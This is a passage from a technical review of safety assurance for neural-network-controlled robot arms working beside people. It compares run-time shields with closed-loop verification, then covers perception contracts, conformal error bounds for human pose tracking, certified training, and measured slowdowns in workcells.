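The argument also has practical support. A shield checks one short movement from one known state, but a verifier has to cover every state the network might encounter. This is why a shield can check a six-jointed arm's movements 250 times a second, while the closed-loop verification tools have not yet handled such an arm beside a person. Engineers can also retrain or replace the network without repeating the shield's proof.

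Wu and colleagues, whose curriculum method verifies the network itself, object that shielding provides no practical formal guarantee for neural network controllers. This is true of the network alone, as its tendency to propose 0.9 m/s shows. It is too strong for the whole robot, because the shield's guarantee holds whatever the network proposes. However, the shield's second premise depends on a model of the robot and its surroundings, a fast check and a safe fallback.

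The shield relies on a model with assumed limits on human speed, braking performance and sensor error. If any of these limits is wrong, a movement that passed the shield's check may still end in a collision. Closed-loop proofs about networks, such as those of Wu and colleagues, depend on the same kind of assumptions, so engineers have reason to test them carefully whichever method they choose.

A shield has to finish its calculation before the robot takes its next action, whereas engineers can spend hours verifying a network before they deploy it. Calculation time is no longer a serious obstacle for robot arms, since the capsule check takes half a millisecond, but it can be for other systems. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that can handle safe sets of almost any shape, becomes impractical with more than four state variables.

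The strongest objection concerns the safe fallback, because the induction works only if every stop ends in a safe state. An arm on a fixed base can usually stop and wait. But a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on someone, and an arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. Thumm and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in the button task. A button could become the wrong one while the robot was touching it, so even a stationary robot could break the rule. They had to leave that rule out of the shield, and their shielded robots still broke it.

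In the simulations of arms near people, interventions were uncommon even with the simple shield, and the extra check removed about nine in ten of them. These results give limited support to another criticism, that frequent interventions make the robot useless for its task. The result could be different in close cooperation, where the person's hands are nearly always within the robot's reach. Engineers may then gain more by changing the safety property than by changing the controller. SARA shield, for example, kept the arm moving much more of the time by allowing low-energy contact instead of requiring a stop.

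If a robot arm can stop quickly and measure the positions of the people near it, a separate safety proof for the network adds little to a shield. A shield is also more practical while a real robot is learning, because the network keeps changing. A robot that has no safe fallback, or that cannot complete the shield's check in time, needs a proof that its controller will never lead it into a state from which it cannot recover.

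Verifying a network that runs behind a shield can still be useful, because it can show that the shield will not have to intervene. For example, if the arm's speed always matched the commands of the two-unit controller from the first section, every movement would pass the 4 ms check with at least 0.23 m to spare. The shield would then interrupt the arm only if the brakes, the sensors or the person behaved differently from the model.

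## Verifying the models that detect and track people

The proofs so far assume that the gap between the robot and the person is known, or allow a fixed error in it. On a real robot, a perception model often estimates the gap from camera images, and a wrong estimate can make the robot unsafe even when the proof about the controller is correct. Suppose a person stands 0.6 m from the arm and the camera system reports 1.5 m. The two-unit controller from the first section then commands 1 m/s, although the required separation distance S(v) at that speed is 0.78 m.

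### The contract between perception and control

Engineers can divide the proof into two parts that share an error bound e. They show that the perception model's reported gap never differs from the true gap d by more than e, and that the controller keeps the robot safe for every reading between d − e and d + e. They can then replace the camera system without repeating the controller's proof, as long as the new system also keeps its errors within e.

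The controller determines how large e may be. Assume that the arm moves at exactly the commanded speed. The most dangerous reading is d + e, which gives a speed of v = d + e − 0.5 until the command reaches its limit of 1 m/s. While the arm moves, d must be at least S(v). Substituting d = v + 0.5 − e gives

e ≤ 0.24 + 0.58v − 0.1v².

The right-hand side is smallest when the arm is barely moving, so the controller tolerates errors of up to 0.24 m at every gap. With an error of 0.3 m, a person at 0.21 m could appear to be at 0.51 m, and the arm would start to move when it should stand still.

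The general term for such an agreement is *perception contract*. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map M that assigns a set of outputs to each true state. The set must contain whatever the perception model outputs in that state, at least in a stated part of the environment. Engineers can then use M in place of the network when they prove that the whole system is safe. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used one to prove that a car stays in its lane. That proof depends on M's sets also containing the model's outputs for images outside the sampled data.

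A running robot must infer the true state from the output of its perception model. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a model to produce a set of states that contains the true one with high probability. A controller that used this set landed a quadcopter safely on its pad despite errors in the vision system, while a controller without the set failed to do so.

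### Why the perception model is the harder half

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs. "All gaps from 0 to 3 m" is one, but no formula describes all images that contain a person, with every possible body, posture, outfit and background. Engineers therefore prove narrower statements about small changes to the pixels of one image, changes they can model (such as brightness or viewpoint), or sensors whose measurements follow from geometry. Network size is a lesser obstacle, since verifiers can already handle some very large image classifiers.

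The bound a proof gives depends on which image changes it covers. Suppose a model estimates distance in metres as a weighted sum of the brightness of four pixels, with weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the estimate can change by up to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.15 m. If the whole image becomes brighter by 0.1, most of the changes cancel and the estimate changes by only 0.01 m. A proof for uniform brightness changes therefore gives a tighter bound and covers something that happens in a workshop, but it does not cover a shadow across half the image. Changes of viewpoint are harder to model because each pixel changes differently.

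According to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), verification of learned object detectors and pose estimators has so far established only *local robustness*, meaning that the output changes little for images similar to a given one. This property does not show that the output is correct. A detector may miss a crouching worker in one image and in every similar image, and a verifier would still correctly classify it as robust.

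### A laser scanner whose geometry has a formula

A LiDAR scanner measures distances with laser beams. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, used the geometry of these beams to verify a robot whose network turns scans directly into movements. Suppose the robot is at position (x, y) and there is a wall along the line x = 4. A beam perpendicular to the wall measures 4 − x. A beam at 45° hits the wall at a point that is 4 − x further along both axes. Both measurements are affine in the robot's position, meaning a linear function plus a constant, as long as each beam keeps hitting the same wall. The method has four steps:

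1. Divide the floor into regions within which each beam always hits the same obstacle edge.
2. For each region, combine the affine formula for the scan with the ReLU network and the robot's equations of motion.
3. Use a solver to find out which regions the robot can reach in one step from each region, and keep every transition that the solver cannot rule out.
4. Mark the regions that contain obstacles as unsafe, then work backwards and mark every region that might lead to them.

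A robot that starts in an unmarked region never hits an obstacle, for unlimited time.

Dividing the floor into regions was fast. With obstacles that had 12 corners in total, a scanner with 8 beams gave 137 regions in 0.03 s, and one with 298 beams gave 142,487 regions in 87 s. Analysing the network took much longer. For a single region, finding all possible on-and-off patterns of the ReLU units took about 2.4 hours for 702 neurons in one hidden layer, and 3.5 hours for only 62 neurons in three hidden layers. Most patterns were impossible. A network with 32 neurons had 11 possible patterns out of about 4.3 billion combinations. With the impossible patterns excluded in advance, checking transitions took between 0.1 s and just over three minutes for the networks tested. Without this step, most checks did not finish within an hour.

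Sun and colleagues assumed that the robot keeps a fixed heading, that the obstacles have flat sides and never move, and that the scanner is exact, leaving scanner uncertainty to future work. If a person walked through the room, the scan would depend on both the robot's position and the person's, so the verifier would have to divide up every combination of the two. It would also need a flat-sided outline that encloses the person's body.

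### From scanners to cameras

Shoukry's group later applied a similar idea to cameras. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, consider a camera that looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. From the camera's focal length and the corners of the sign, they calculate which pixels the sign fills for each camera pose, meaning its position and orientation. They write this calculation as a network with fixed weights and use it to generate images. A second network learns to recover the pose from the image. Their theorem bounds its error by

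(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image, η is the spacing of a grid of test poses, and ε is the largest error on that grid. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. For example, if δ and η are both 0.01 m, L₁L₂ is 4, and ε is 0.05 m, the error is at most 0.02 × 5 + 0.05 = 0.15 m. If up to n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L₂√n, regardless of where those pixels are in the image.

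The theorem covers every pose in the region, including poses absent from training, but only if its constants are right. Santa Cruz and colleagues estimated δ from sampled poses, so two poses between the samples could be harder to tell apart than the sampled ones. A finite L₁ can hold only for movements above some minimum size or for a smoothed version of the image, because the images are black and white and a pixel at the edge of the sign flips all at once, however little the camera moves.

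The sign must also be fully visible, and a large object in front of it would exceed the limit on wrong pixels. In tests with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the pose estimates agreed with the bound. The method could help a mobile robot estimate its position from a sign on the wall, but it does not apply to detecting people, because a person's outline changes with posture, clothing and build.

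### Training a perception model on sets of images

Certified training works for perception models as well as for controllers, and makes their errors easier to bound. It replaces each training image with a set of images, such as all versions of it within a range of brightness, and uses a loss that penalises a bound on the largest error over that set.

Suppose a model combines two estimates of a person's distance, one from the point where the feet touch the floor, with weight w, and one from the person's apparent height, with weight 1 − w. On clean training images both estimates are exact, so the ordinary loss is zero for every w. Under the modelled changes, the estimate from the feet can be wrong by 0.05 m and the estimate from height by 0.2 m. The largest possible error is 0.2 − 0.15w, so training on sets raises w to 1. This reduces the largest error from 0.125 m with equal weights to 0.05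 m.

The bound covers only the sets used in training. If a bench hides the person's feet, the image lies outside those sets, and the trained model relies entirely on the feet. A verifier could compute new bounds around each camera image while the robot runs, but these would show only that the estimate is stable, not that it is correct. For camera images of whole human bodies, recent work offers statistical error bounds instead.

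### Error bounds from held-out data

Conformal prediction, which Xu and colleagues used to assess their tracking controllers, can also use a perception model's past errors to bound its next one. It treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size or structure. Engineers set aside images that they did not use for training, measure the true distances with a more accurate system, and record the model's errors. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for calculating the bound. With K recorded errors sorted from smallest to largest and a permitted miss rate of δ, the bound is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

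For 99 recorded errors and a miss rate of 5%, the bound is the error at position 100 × 0.95 = 95 when they are sorted from smallest to largest. If that error is 0.12 m, the next error is at most 0.12 m with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 recorded errors, and a miss rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

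An error matters for safety only if the person is closer than reported. Engineers can therefore record the reported distance minus the true distance, and the rule then gives a one-sided bound, which is often smaller than a two-sided one.

The argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. If engineers collect the images in summer and the robot works in winter, when people wear thick coats, the new error may tend to be larger than the others. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from one video are also a poor sample, because they show almost the same scene and reveal little about the next person.

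Like Xu and colleagues' figure of 99.9%, the 95% is an average over samples. Some samples of 99 errors contain too few large ones, which makes the bound too small. If errors vary continuously, about one sample in 40 gives a bound that new errors exceed more than 10% of the time. Engineers can reduce this risk by using a larger error from the sample as the bound. If they use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th, about 96% of samples give a bound that holds at least 95% of the time.

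Even if a 5% miss rate is accurate, it is high for a robot that makes many decisions. A camera that takes 25 images per second produces 90,000 images in an hour, and on average 4,500 of them would have an error above the bound. If misses were independent, the chance of having none in 100 images would be about 0.6%. In practice, misses tend to come in runs, because whatever confuses the model in one image is usually still there in the next. Runs don't change the average, but they are more dangerous than the same number of misses scattered over an hour, because the robot has no good reading until the run ends.

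A worst-case proof with a bound of 0.12 m would rule out misses within its set of inputs. Conformal prediction allows some misses and does not limit which inputs they fall on. If kneeling people make up 3% of the images, the model could misjudge all of them and still meet the 5% limit. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each particular input is impossible without further assumptions.

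### Conformal sets inside a robot's shield

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used much lower miss rates to connect cameras to SARA shield, the run-time safeguard from the section on safety properties. One network finds 13 joints of the body in each camera image, and the system works out their positions in space. A second network uses the last 50 poses to predict the next ten, which cover 0.4 s, and estimates its uncertainty for each joint. Conformal prediction then scales this uncertainty to give a sphere that should contain the joint with 99.99% probability. The shield joins neighbouring spheres into capsules and checks whether the arm can stop before it reaches them.

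The team tested the system on recordings from Human3.6M, a public collection of human movements, and compared it with a simpler prediction in which the last measured pose grows at 2 m/s in every direction:

| Prediction | Median volume (m³) | Predictions with at least one miss | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, separate scaling for each joint and time | 0.090 | 1.3% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
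| Conformal, one scaling for all joints and times | 0.413 | 0.05% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Last pose growing at 2 m/s | 0.686 | 0.29% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned uncertainty without calibration | 0.011 | 18% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Of the three methods that reached the team's target of fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the first leaves the robot the most room. A single sphere misses 0.016% of the time, which is above the intended 0.01%. Each prediction contains 130 spheres, so 1.3% of predictions contain at least one miss. The team calibrated the system on one person and tested it on another, so the errors were probably not quite exchangeable.

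Most failed predictions are harmless because the arm is somewhere else. To estimate how many are dangerous, Thumm and colleagues placed all 436 at random around a simulated arm, 265 billion times in total. In four cases, the person and the arm came into contact although the shield had approved the movement. From this, the team calculated a rate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999% confidence. That rate is within the range for performance level d, a reliability grade in the ISO 13849-1 standard that designers of collaborative robots commonly aim for. The team calls the result necessary but not sufficient, because the standard also has requirements for hardware and software, and their system has no backup channel.

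The figure depends on how long the person is in the arm's path, which was 2.3 minutes per hour in the simulation. If the risk grows in proportion to this time, someone who works there for the whole hour faces a rate about 26 times as high, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is well outside level d. The team also removed recordings in which any part of the body moved faster than 2 m/s, and assumed that exactly one person was present throughout.

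A monitor rejects unfamiliar images. When it does, the system uses the pose it had earlier predicted for that moment, and it accepts new predictions again after three valid images in a row. This reduced interruptions by 24% compared with waiting for 50 valid images. The conformal guarantee does not cover the reused predictions. The monitor removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions, so the other 434 came from images it had classified as familiar.

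Speed is another concern, because a new image arrives every 40 ms but the median processing time was 66 ms, more than half of it for the monitor's check of the images. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 13 cm in 66 ms. The team leaves real-time guarantees to future work. In trials on a real Franka arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, but the team does not report how many trials it ran.

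### A body-part monitor with tests but no proof

Bricher and Müller took a more conventional approach in their 2025 study of separation monitoring. They measured the errors of four deep-learning methods and put the results into the separation formula. When someone comes too close, the robot slows to a speed that depends on the nearest body part, such as 100 mm/s for a hand and 50 mm/s for the head. They tested the system on a robot that tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it:

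| Method | Longest delay (ms) | Distance a person covers in that time (m) | Position error in three directions (mm) | Time per work cycle (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 | 0.59 | 346, 767, 399 | 24.8 |
| Outline of the body | 559 | 0.89 | 346, 416, 334 | 25.6 |
| Joint positions | 305 | 0.49 | 131, 57, 206 | 22.8 |
| Outline of each body part | 812 | 1.30 | 87, 71, 151 | 22.8 |
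| Laser scanner | – | – | – | 27.0 |

Outlining each body part was the slowest method but the most accurate, and it shortened the work cycle by about 15% compared with the laser scanner. This is useful evidence about efficiency, but the evidence about safety is weaker because the position errors in the table are not limits in the sense of a contract. Bricher and Müller calculated them from average errors and standard deviations. If errors followed a normal distribution, about 16% would be more than one standard deviation above the average. A conformal bound from the same data would at least have had a stated miss rate.

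In the detailed measurements, when the test subject sat 5.5 m from the camera with arms stretched out, the body-part method misplaced the left forearm by an average of 0.94 m in one direction, far more than the 87 mm in the table. It did not find the forearm in 41% of the images. These errors matter because an outstretched arm is often the part of the body closest to the robot. If the system detects only the torso, it overestimates the person's distance from the robot, and the robot may keep moving at full speed.

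Bricher and Müller describe the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety device. They tested it with one person doing one task, for ten work cycles per method. They say practical use would require several cameras, fail-safe behaviour and certification.

### Missed people and hidden limbs

When a detector misses a person, it gives no position for an error bound to apply to, so the contract must also require the model to report everyone within a certain range. In conformal prediction, engineers can count a missed person as an infinite error. If 5% of errors may exceed the bound, then with 99 recorded errors the bound is the 95th smallest, which is still finite with up to four missed people. A fifth makes the bound infinite, and the robot has to treat the whole workspace as occupied.

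Many systems discard uncertain detections, which is risky when the object may be a person. *Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives practical guidance on monitoring a collaborative robot with an overhead camera. Its example system ignores any detection with a confidence below 80%, and the guidance relies on later images to make up for a missed detection. This works when a detection drops out briefly, but not when the network overlooks a person for several seconds. Slowing the robot for uncertain detections as well would be safer, but it would cause more false alarms.

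The method in the same guidance widens the box around each person to allow for camera calibration errors. Wang and colleagues calibrated the camera five times, found a spread of 5 cm, and added 5, 10 or 15 cm for confidence levels of 68, 95 or 99.7%. These percentages cover only the conversion from pixels to positions on the floor, not the chance that the network draws the box in the wrong place or draws none. The guidance states that the method is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system.

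If a person disappears behind a machine, the system can keep their last known position and expand the human occupancy set around it. At 1.6 m/s, the set's radius grows by 0.8 m in half a second, so a nearby robot soon has to stop. This fallback protects only people the camera has already seen. To protect anyone else, the robot must treat every hidden space large enough for a person as occupied, or engineers must arrange the workspace so that no such space is within the robot's reach.

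A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and the robot always uses the smaller of the two reported gaps. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. But if a stack of boxes blocks both sensors in a tenth of the cases where the camera misses someone, both fail at least once in 10,000 cases. Mounting the sensors on opposite sides of the workspace would remove many of these shared failures. A laser scanner also does not need to recognise people, because it can treat any unexpected object as a person. The robot then stops for trolleys and boxes too, but an unusual posture or a thick coat cannot make the scanner classify a person as harmless.

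## Measuring what verified safety costs

A safety proof has to allow for sensor errors, braking distances and fast-moving people, and every allowance makes the robot slower or its network harder to train. The size of these effects varies widely, even between the tasks in Wu and colleagues' study. Engineers need a carefully designed comparison to measure them on their own robot.

### Four controllers on the same tasks

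A fair comparison includes four controllers:

- *Unconstrained:* training rewards only the task.
- *Penalty-trained:* training also deducts reward for collisions.
- *Shielded:* the network runs behind a run-time safeguard.
- *Verified:* a verifier has proved the network safe in closed loop.

The unconstrained controller shows how fast the robot could do the task if safety did not matter, but it can run only in simulation. The shielded controller is the realistic alternative to the verified one, because both can work near people. All four controllers need the same robot model, starting states, recorded human movements and assumed limits on human speed. The engineers should put equal effort into tuning each one and train each several times from different random weights.

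Average task time can mislead if the controllers fail on different tasks. Suppose a test has 70 targets in the open and 30 behind a person. The unconstrained arm reaches each open target in 8 s but collides on the way to the others. The verified arm also takes 8 s for each open target, and it reaches the others in 15 s each by going around the person. The verified arm's average is 10.1 s, so it looks 26% slower, although both arms take the same time on the targets they both reach. Engineers should compare times only on tasks that both controllers complete and report success rates separately.

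Stops per hour are easier to interpret than a percentage of actions. If a controller acts five times a second and its shield intervenes in 2.5% of actions, the robot stops or slows abruptly 450 times an hour.

The share of starting states that a verifier proves safe is worth reporting for all four networks, because a penalty-trained network may fall only slightly short of a full proof, as in Wu and colleagues' lane-following task. For the shielded robot, the engineers should also report which states the shield's own proof covers. Training time should include the verifier's running time and any failed attempts.

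### How a weak baseline distorts the result

Research on image classifiers shows how much a neglected baseline can matter. *Certified accuracy*, the usual measure in this field, is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the pixels alters the classification. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly.

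*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main certified training methods with the same network design and verifier and with carefully tuned settings, and corrected mistakes in how earlier programs normalised each batch of data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the published certified accuracy was 93.10% for simple interval training and 93.62% for the best newer methods. Retuning raised these figures to 93.80% and 93.95%, cutting the newer methods' lead from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points. The retuned interval training also beat every published result of the newer methods. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, CROWN-IBP trailed SABR by 2.5 points in the published figures but led it by 1.2 points after retuning.

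Rerunning a competitor's method can also make it look worse than it is. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reported a certified accuracy of 64.60% for its method, CC-Dist, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma ran CC-Dist in their own setup for *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), they got 59.80%. Their method, AD-CERT, reached about 65%, which is about half a point above De Palma's figure for CC-Dist and more than five points above their own. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist might narrow the gap.

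The same problems can arise with robots. A verified controller will look fast compared with one that stops the robot whenever anyone enters the room, and slow compared with an unconstrained controller that nobody could use.

### Three sources of lost time

Even a fair comparison gives only the total loss in performance. Part of that loss comes from safety itself, and any safe controller would share it. Another part comes from loose bounds, which make training restrict the network more than the property requires. The rest comes from cautious assumptions about people, which would slow the robot even with a perfect proof.

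Suppose an arm with a top speed of 2 m/s has to travel 1 m while passing a person who stays 0.7 m away. The arm must keep the separation distance given in the section on safety properties. People in this workcell never approach faster than 0.5 m/s, but the engineers assume 1.6 m/s. The verifier's upper bound on the commanded speed is also 0.1 m/s too high, so training has to lower the command by 0.1 m/s.

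| Conditions | Highest speed (m/s) | Time for 1 m (s) | Added time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 2.00 | 0.50 | – |
| Safety rule, people approach at up to 0.5 m/s | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Safety rule, assumed limit of 1.6 m/s | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a loose bound | 0.77 | 1.30 | 0.15 |

The cautious assumption about human speed adds the most time here, so better evidence about how people move would help more than a tighter verifier. The losses also compound. With the lower human speed, the same loose bound would have added only 0.04 s, because a difference of 0.1 m/s changes a fast arm's travel time less than a slow arm's.

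Engineers can measure the three parts by changing one condition at a time. They first run a planner with exact checks and the highest speeds in their recordings of people. They then run it with the limits they intend to assume, and finally replace the planner with the verified network. Where to divide the first two parts is partly a matter of judgement. If someone in the workcell occasionally approaches at 1.6 m/s, safety itself requires most of the 0.51 s, because no controller can know in advance when that will happen.

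In the small training example, part of the drop from 1.0 to 0.616 m/s was needed to obey the rule under sensor error, and part came from adjusting a single bias, which slowed the arm at every distance.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Networks trained on tighter bounds often turn out worse than those trained on looser ones, which is surprising if loose bounds hold a network back. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) studied why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bound. Intervals, the loosest, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 70.2% for CROWN, a form of linear relaxation, and 69.8% for zonotopes.

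Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one kind of bound is always tighter than another, a perfect training algorithm would do at least as well with the tighter one. So when tighter bounds give worse results in practice, the problem must be in the search for good weights. They found that tight bounds can make this search harder because some jump when a weight changes slightly, and others vary in such a complicated way that gradient descent gets stuck.

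Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate the jump with a single unit:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1.

The output never falls below 1, whatever the weight w. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. If w is zero or negative, it uses slope 0 and gives the correct lower bound of 1. If w is positive, it uses slope 1 and gives a lower bound of w, which is only 0.1 when w = 0.1.

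Suppose we need to prove that the output is at least 0.9. Training on the gradient of the bound raises w from 0.1 to 0.9, although the unit already met this requirement. Lowering w by 0.1 to zero would have been enough, because the bound jumps there, but the gradient doesn't reflect that jump. Interval analysis gives a bound of exactly 1 for every w up to 1, so interval training would not have changed the weight.

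Balauca and colleagues removed such jumps by averaging the loss over many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights. The table gives the certified accuracy in their main comparison:

| Bound used in training | Ordinary gradient (%) | Smoothed gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP, between the other two in tightness | 88.76 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly, mathematically the same as CROWN | 90.04 | 91.88 |

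As the theory predicts, the tightest bound gave the best network with smoothing, but it beat ordinary interval training by only 0.65 points. The size of the random changes also matters. In one test, changes with a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a misleading minimum in the loss, but changes ten times as large flattened the loss almost completely.

Most leading methods keep the interval bound and dilute it instead. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses the loss

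L = (1 − α)L_attack + αL_interval,

where L_attack comes from the worst pixel changes that an attack can find. The first term underestimates the worst case and the second overestimates it. The mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value proves nothing, and the proof has to come from a verifier after training. Melis and colleagues varied α in a similar loss. As they lowered it, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy rose too at first, then fell steeply once the interval term became too weak.

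### What certification costs image classifiers

These recent results for a seven-layer network show standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it, in percent. Pixel changes are on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two columns of results come from Mao and colleagues.

| Images and largest pixel change | Ordinary training | Intervals only | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
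| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 / – | 98.5 / 93.8 | – | 98.9 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 / – | 67.5 / 56.0 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 79.2 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 / – | 48.5 / 35.3 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 / – | 26.8 / 19.8 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

CC-Dist and AD-CERT both train the network to imitate a *teacher*, a network that has learned to resist attacks. Their certified accuracies differ only slightly. For the larger change on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads by 0.3 points, but De Palma reports an uncertainty of ±0.5 points in CC-Dist's average over six runs.

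The teacher also helps to separate the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the accuracy lost by making that robustness provable. For the larger change on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy falls from 91.3% with ordinary training to 73.6% for AD-CERT's teacher and 53.7% for AD-CERT itself. Learning to resist attacks therefore lowers accuracy by about 18 points, and making the robustness provable lowers it by another 20. For the smaller change, the two drops are about 3 and 9 points. This division is only approximate, because a stronger attack might defeat the teacher more often. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images tested.

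The verifier accounts for little of the lost accuracy. For the smaller change to CIFAR-10 images, the AD-CERT network classified 68.4% of them correctly under attack and the verifier proved 65.1% robust, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points. Certified accuracy also depends on the network's design. SortNet, which limits how fast its output can change, reached 40.4% for the larger change to the images, well above any of the ReLU networks.

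### How far these figures apply to control

The percentages do not carry over to robot controllers. A certified accuracy of 65% means that the proof fails for about a third of the images, whereas a robot must be safe from every state in which it may start. Making a classifier robust also causes it to give more wrong answers, while a controller can often gain robustness by moving more slowly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but the verified controllers in the 2026 competition results handled only 4 to 12 state variables. With so few variables, a verifier can split the input range and tighten its bounds in ways that would be impractical for images. However, a controller's bounds loosen at every step of the closed loop, which doesn't happen when a network classifies one image.

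The training difficulties are more likely to carry over to control, because both fields use the same bounds on ReLU units. The ranking of the bounds may still differ. Zonotopes did worst in the digit experiment but worked well in the control tasks of Wendl and colleagues, perhaps because a penalty on the width of a set is easier to train on than a worst-case error. Smoothing could also suit non-differentiable closed-loop verifiers, since one version needs only the bound's value. However, Balauca and colleagues experimented with classifiers, so its benefit for control is untested.

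The results apply more directly to a camera model that recognises people, though still only for small changes to the test images.

### Measured slowdowns in workcells

Cautious assumptions about people slow a robot whether or not it uses a neural network, so trials of run-time safeguards help show how much time verified safety takes. In Pereira and colleagues' user study, 28 people assembled a jigsaw puzzle, fetching each piece from the base of a moving arm. The arm lost a median of 36.2 s per trial with the verified planner, compared with 56.6 s when it stopped for anyone inside a fixed zone. Dividing by the median trial length gives a loss of about 26% of the arm's working time with the planner and 44% with the zone.

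The time people took to finish the puzzle did not differ significantly between the two systems. After 12 trials, those who had worked with the fixed zone felt safer than those who had worked with the planner, a difference that comparing robot time alone would not show.

Both systems assumed that people move at up to 2.0 m/s. The arm was slow and needed at most 0.186 s to react and stop, so assuming 1.6 m/s would have shortened the safety distance by only 7 cm. For a heavy robot that needs one second, the same change would shorten it by 40 cm. The loss may therefore be more than 26% for larger machines. It may be less in ordinary work, because the task made people reach into the robot's space repeatedly.

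Many factories use coarser rules than this planner. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that installers often rely on fixed zones, so the real slowdown can differ from what the ISO formula suggests. In their packaging trial, the speed depended on the distance between the robot's tool and the centre of the person's body:

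| Distance (m) | Speed, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| up to 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 50% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 75% |
| over 1.6 | 100% |

The steps themselves slow the robot. If the distance is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.6 m, the robot averages 55% of its normal speed. If each speed is just safe at the near edge of its zone, raising the speed linearly with distance from one edge to the next would also be safe, because the required distance grows faster and faster with speed. The robot could then average 67.5% of its normal speed.

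Faroni and colleagues trained a network to predict the slowdown from the positions and destinations of the robot and the person, without giving it the rule. In simulation, the better of two designs predicted the current speed with a typical error of 1.6% of normal speed, or 3.9% when the person's measured position had random errors of about 5 cm. They then recorded 90 minutes of real work and predicted the average slowdown over the next 14 or 19 s. They describe these predictions as accurate but give no overall error figure, and they did not measure how much the safety rule reduced production.

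The network only predicts what the safety system will do, so a wrong prediction can disrupt the schedule but cannot make the robot unsafe. The team plans to use the predictions to choose the robot's next task. For example, a robot that fills the far box while a person works at the near one would lose less time under the same safety rule.

### Costs reported by the controller studies

Studies of controllers and safeguards report the drawbacks of verified safety in different units and against different baselines, and no study in the table reports all five measures for all four kinds of controller.

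| Study | Reported cost or saving | Compared with | Conditions that limit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, verified network | reward 44% lower in lane following, 16% lower for a three-dimensional quadrotor, similar in three other tasks | best of five other safe learning methods | simulation; proofs cover 15 to 80 steps |
| Wendl and colleagues, training on sets | training under twice as long on three small tasks, almost eight times as long on the hopper | ordinary DDPG | simulation; no closed-loop proof for the hopper |
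| Krasowski and colleagues, shield | higher reward | average unprotected controller | simulated pendulum and quadrotor; no people |
| Thumm and Althoff, shield | same success rate, about 65% | unprotected controller | simulation; one recorded human movement |
| SARA shield | 92.6% of the path covered with energy limits, 59.2% when stopping before contact | arm without a safeguard | simulation; six people recorded beside a stationary robot |
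| Pereira and colleagues, verified planner | 36% less idle time | stop in a fixed zone | real arm; 28 people; no neural network |
| Bricher and Müller, camera monitor | work cycle about 15% shorter | laser scanner | real robot; one person; no proof |

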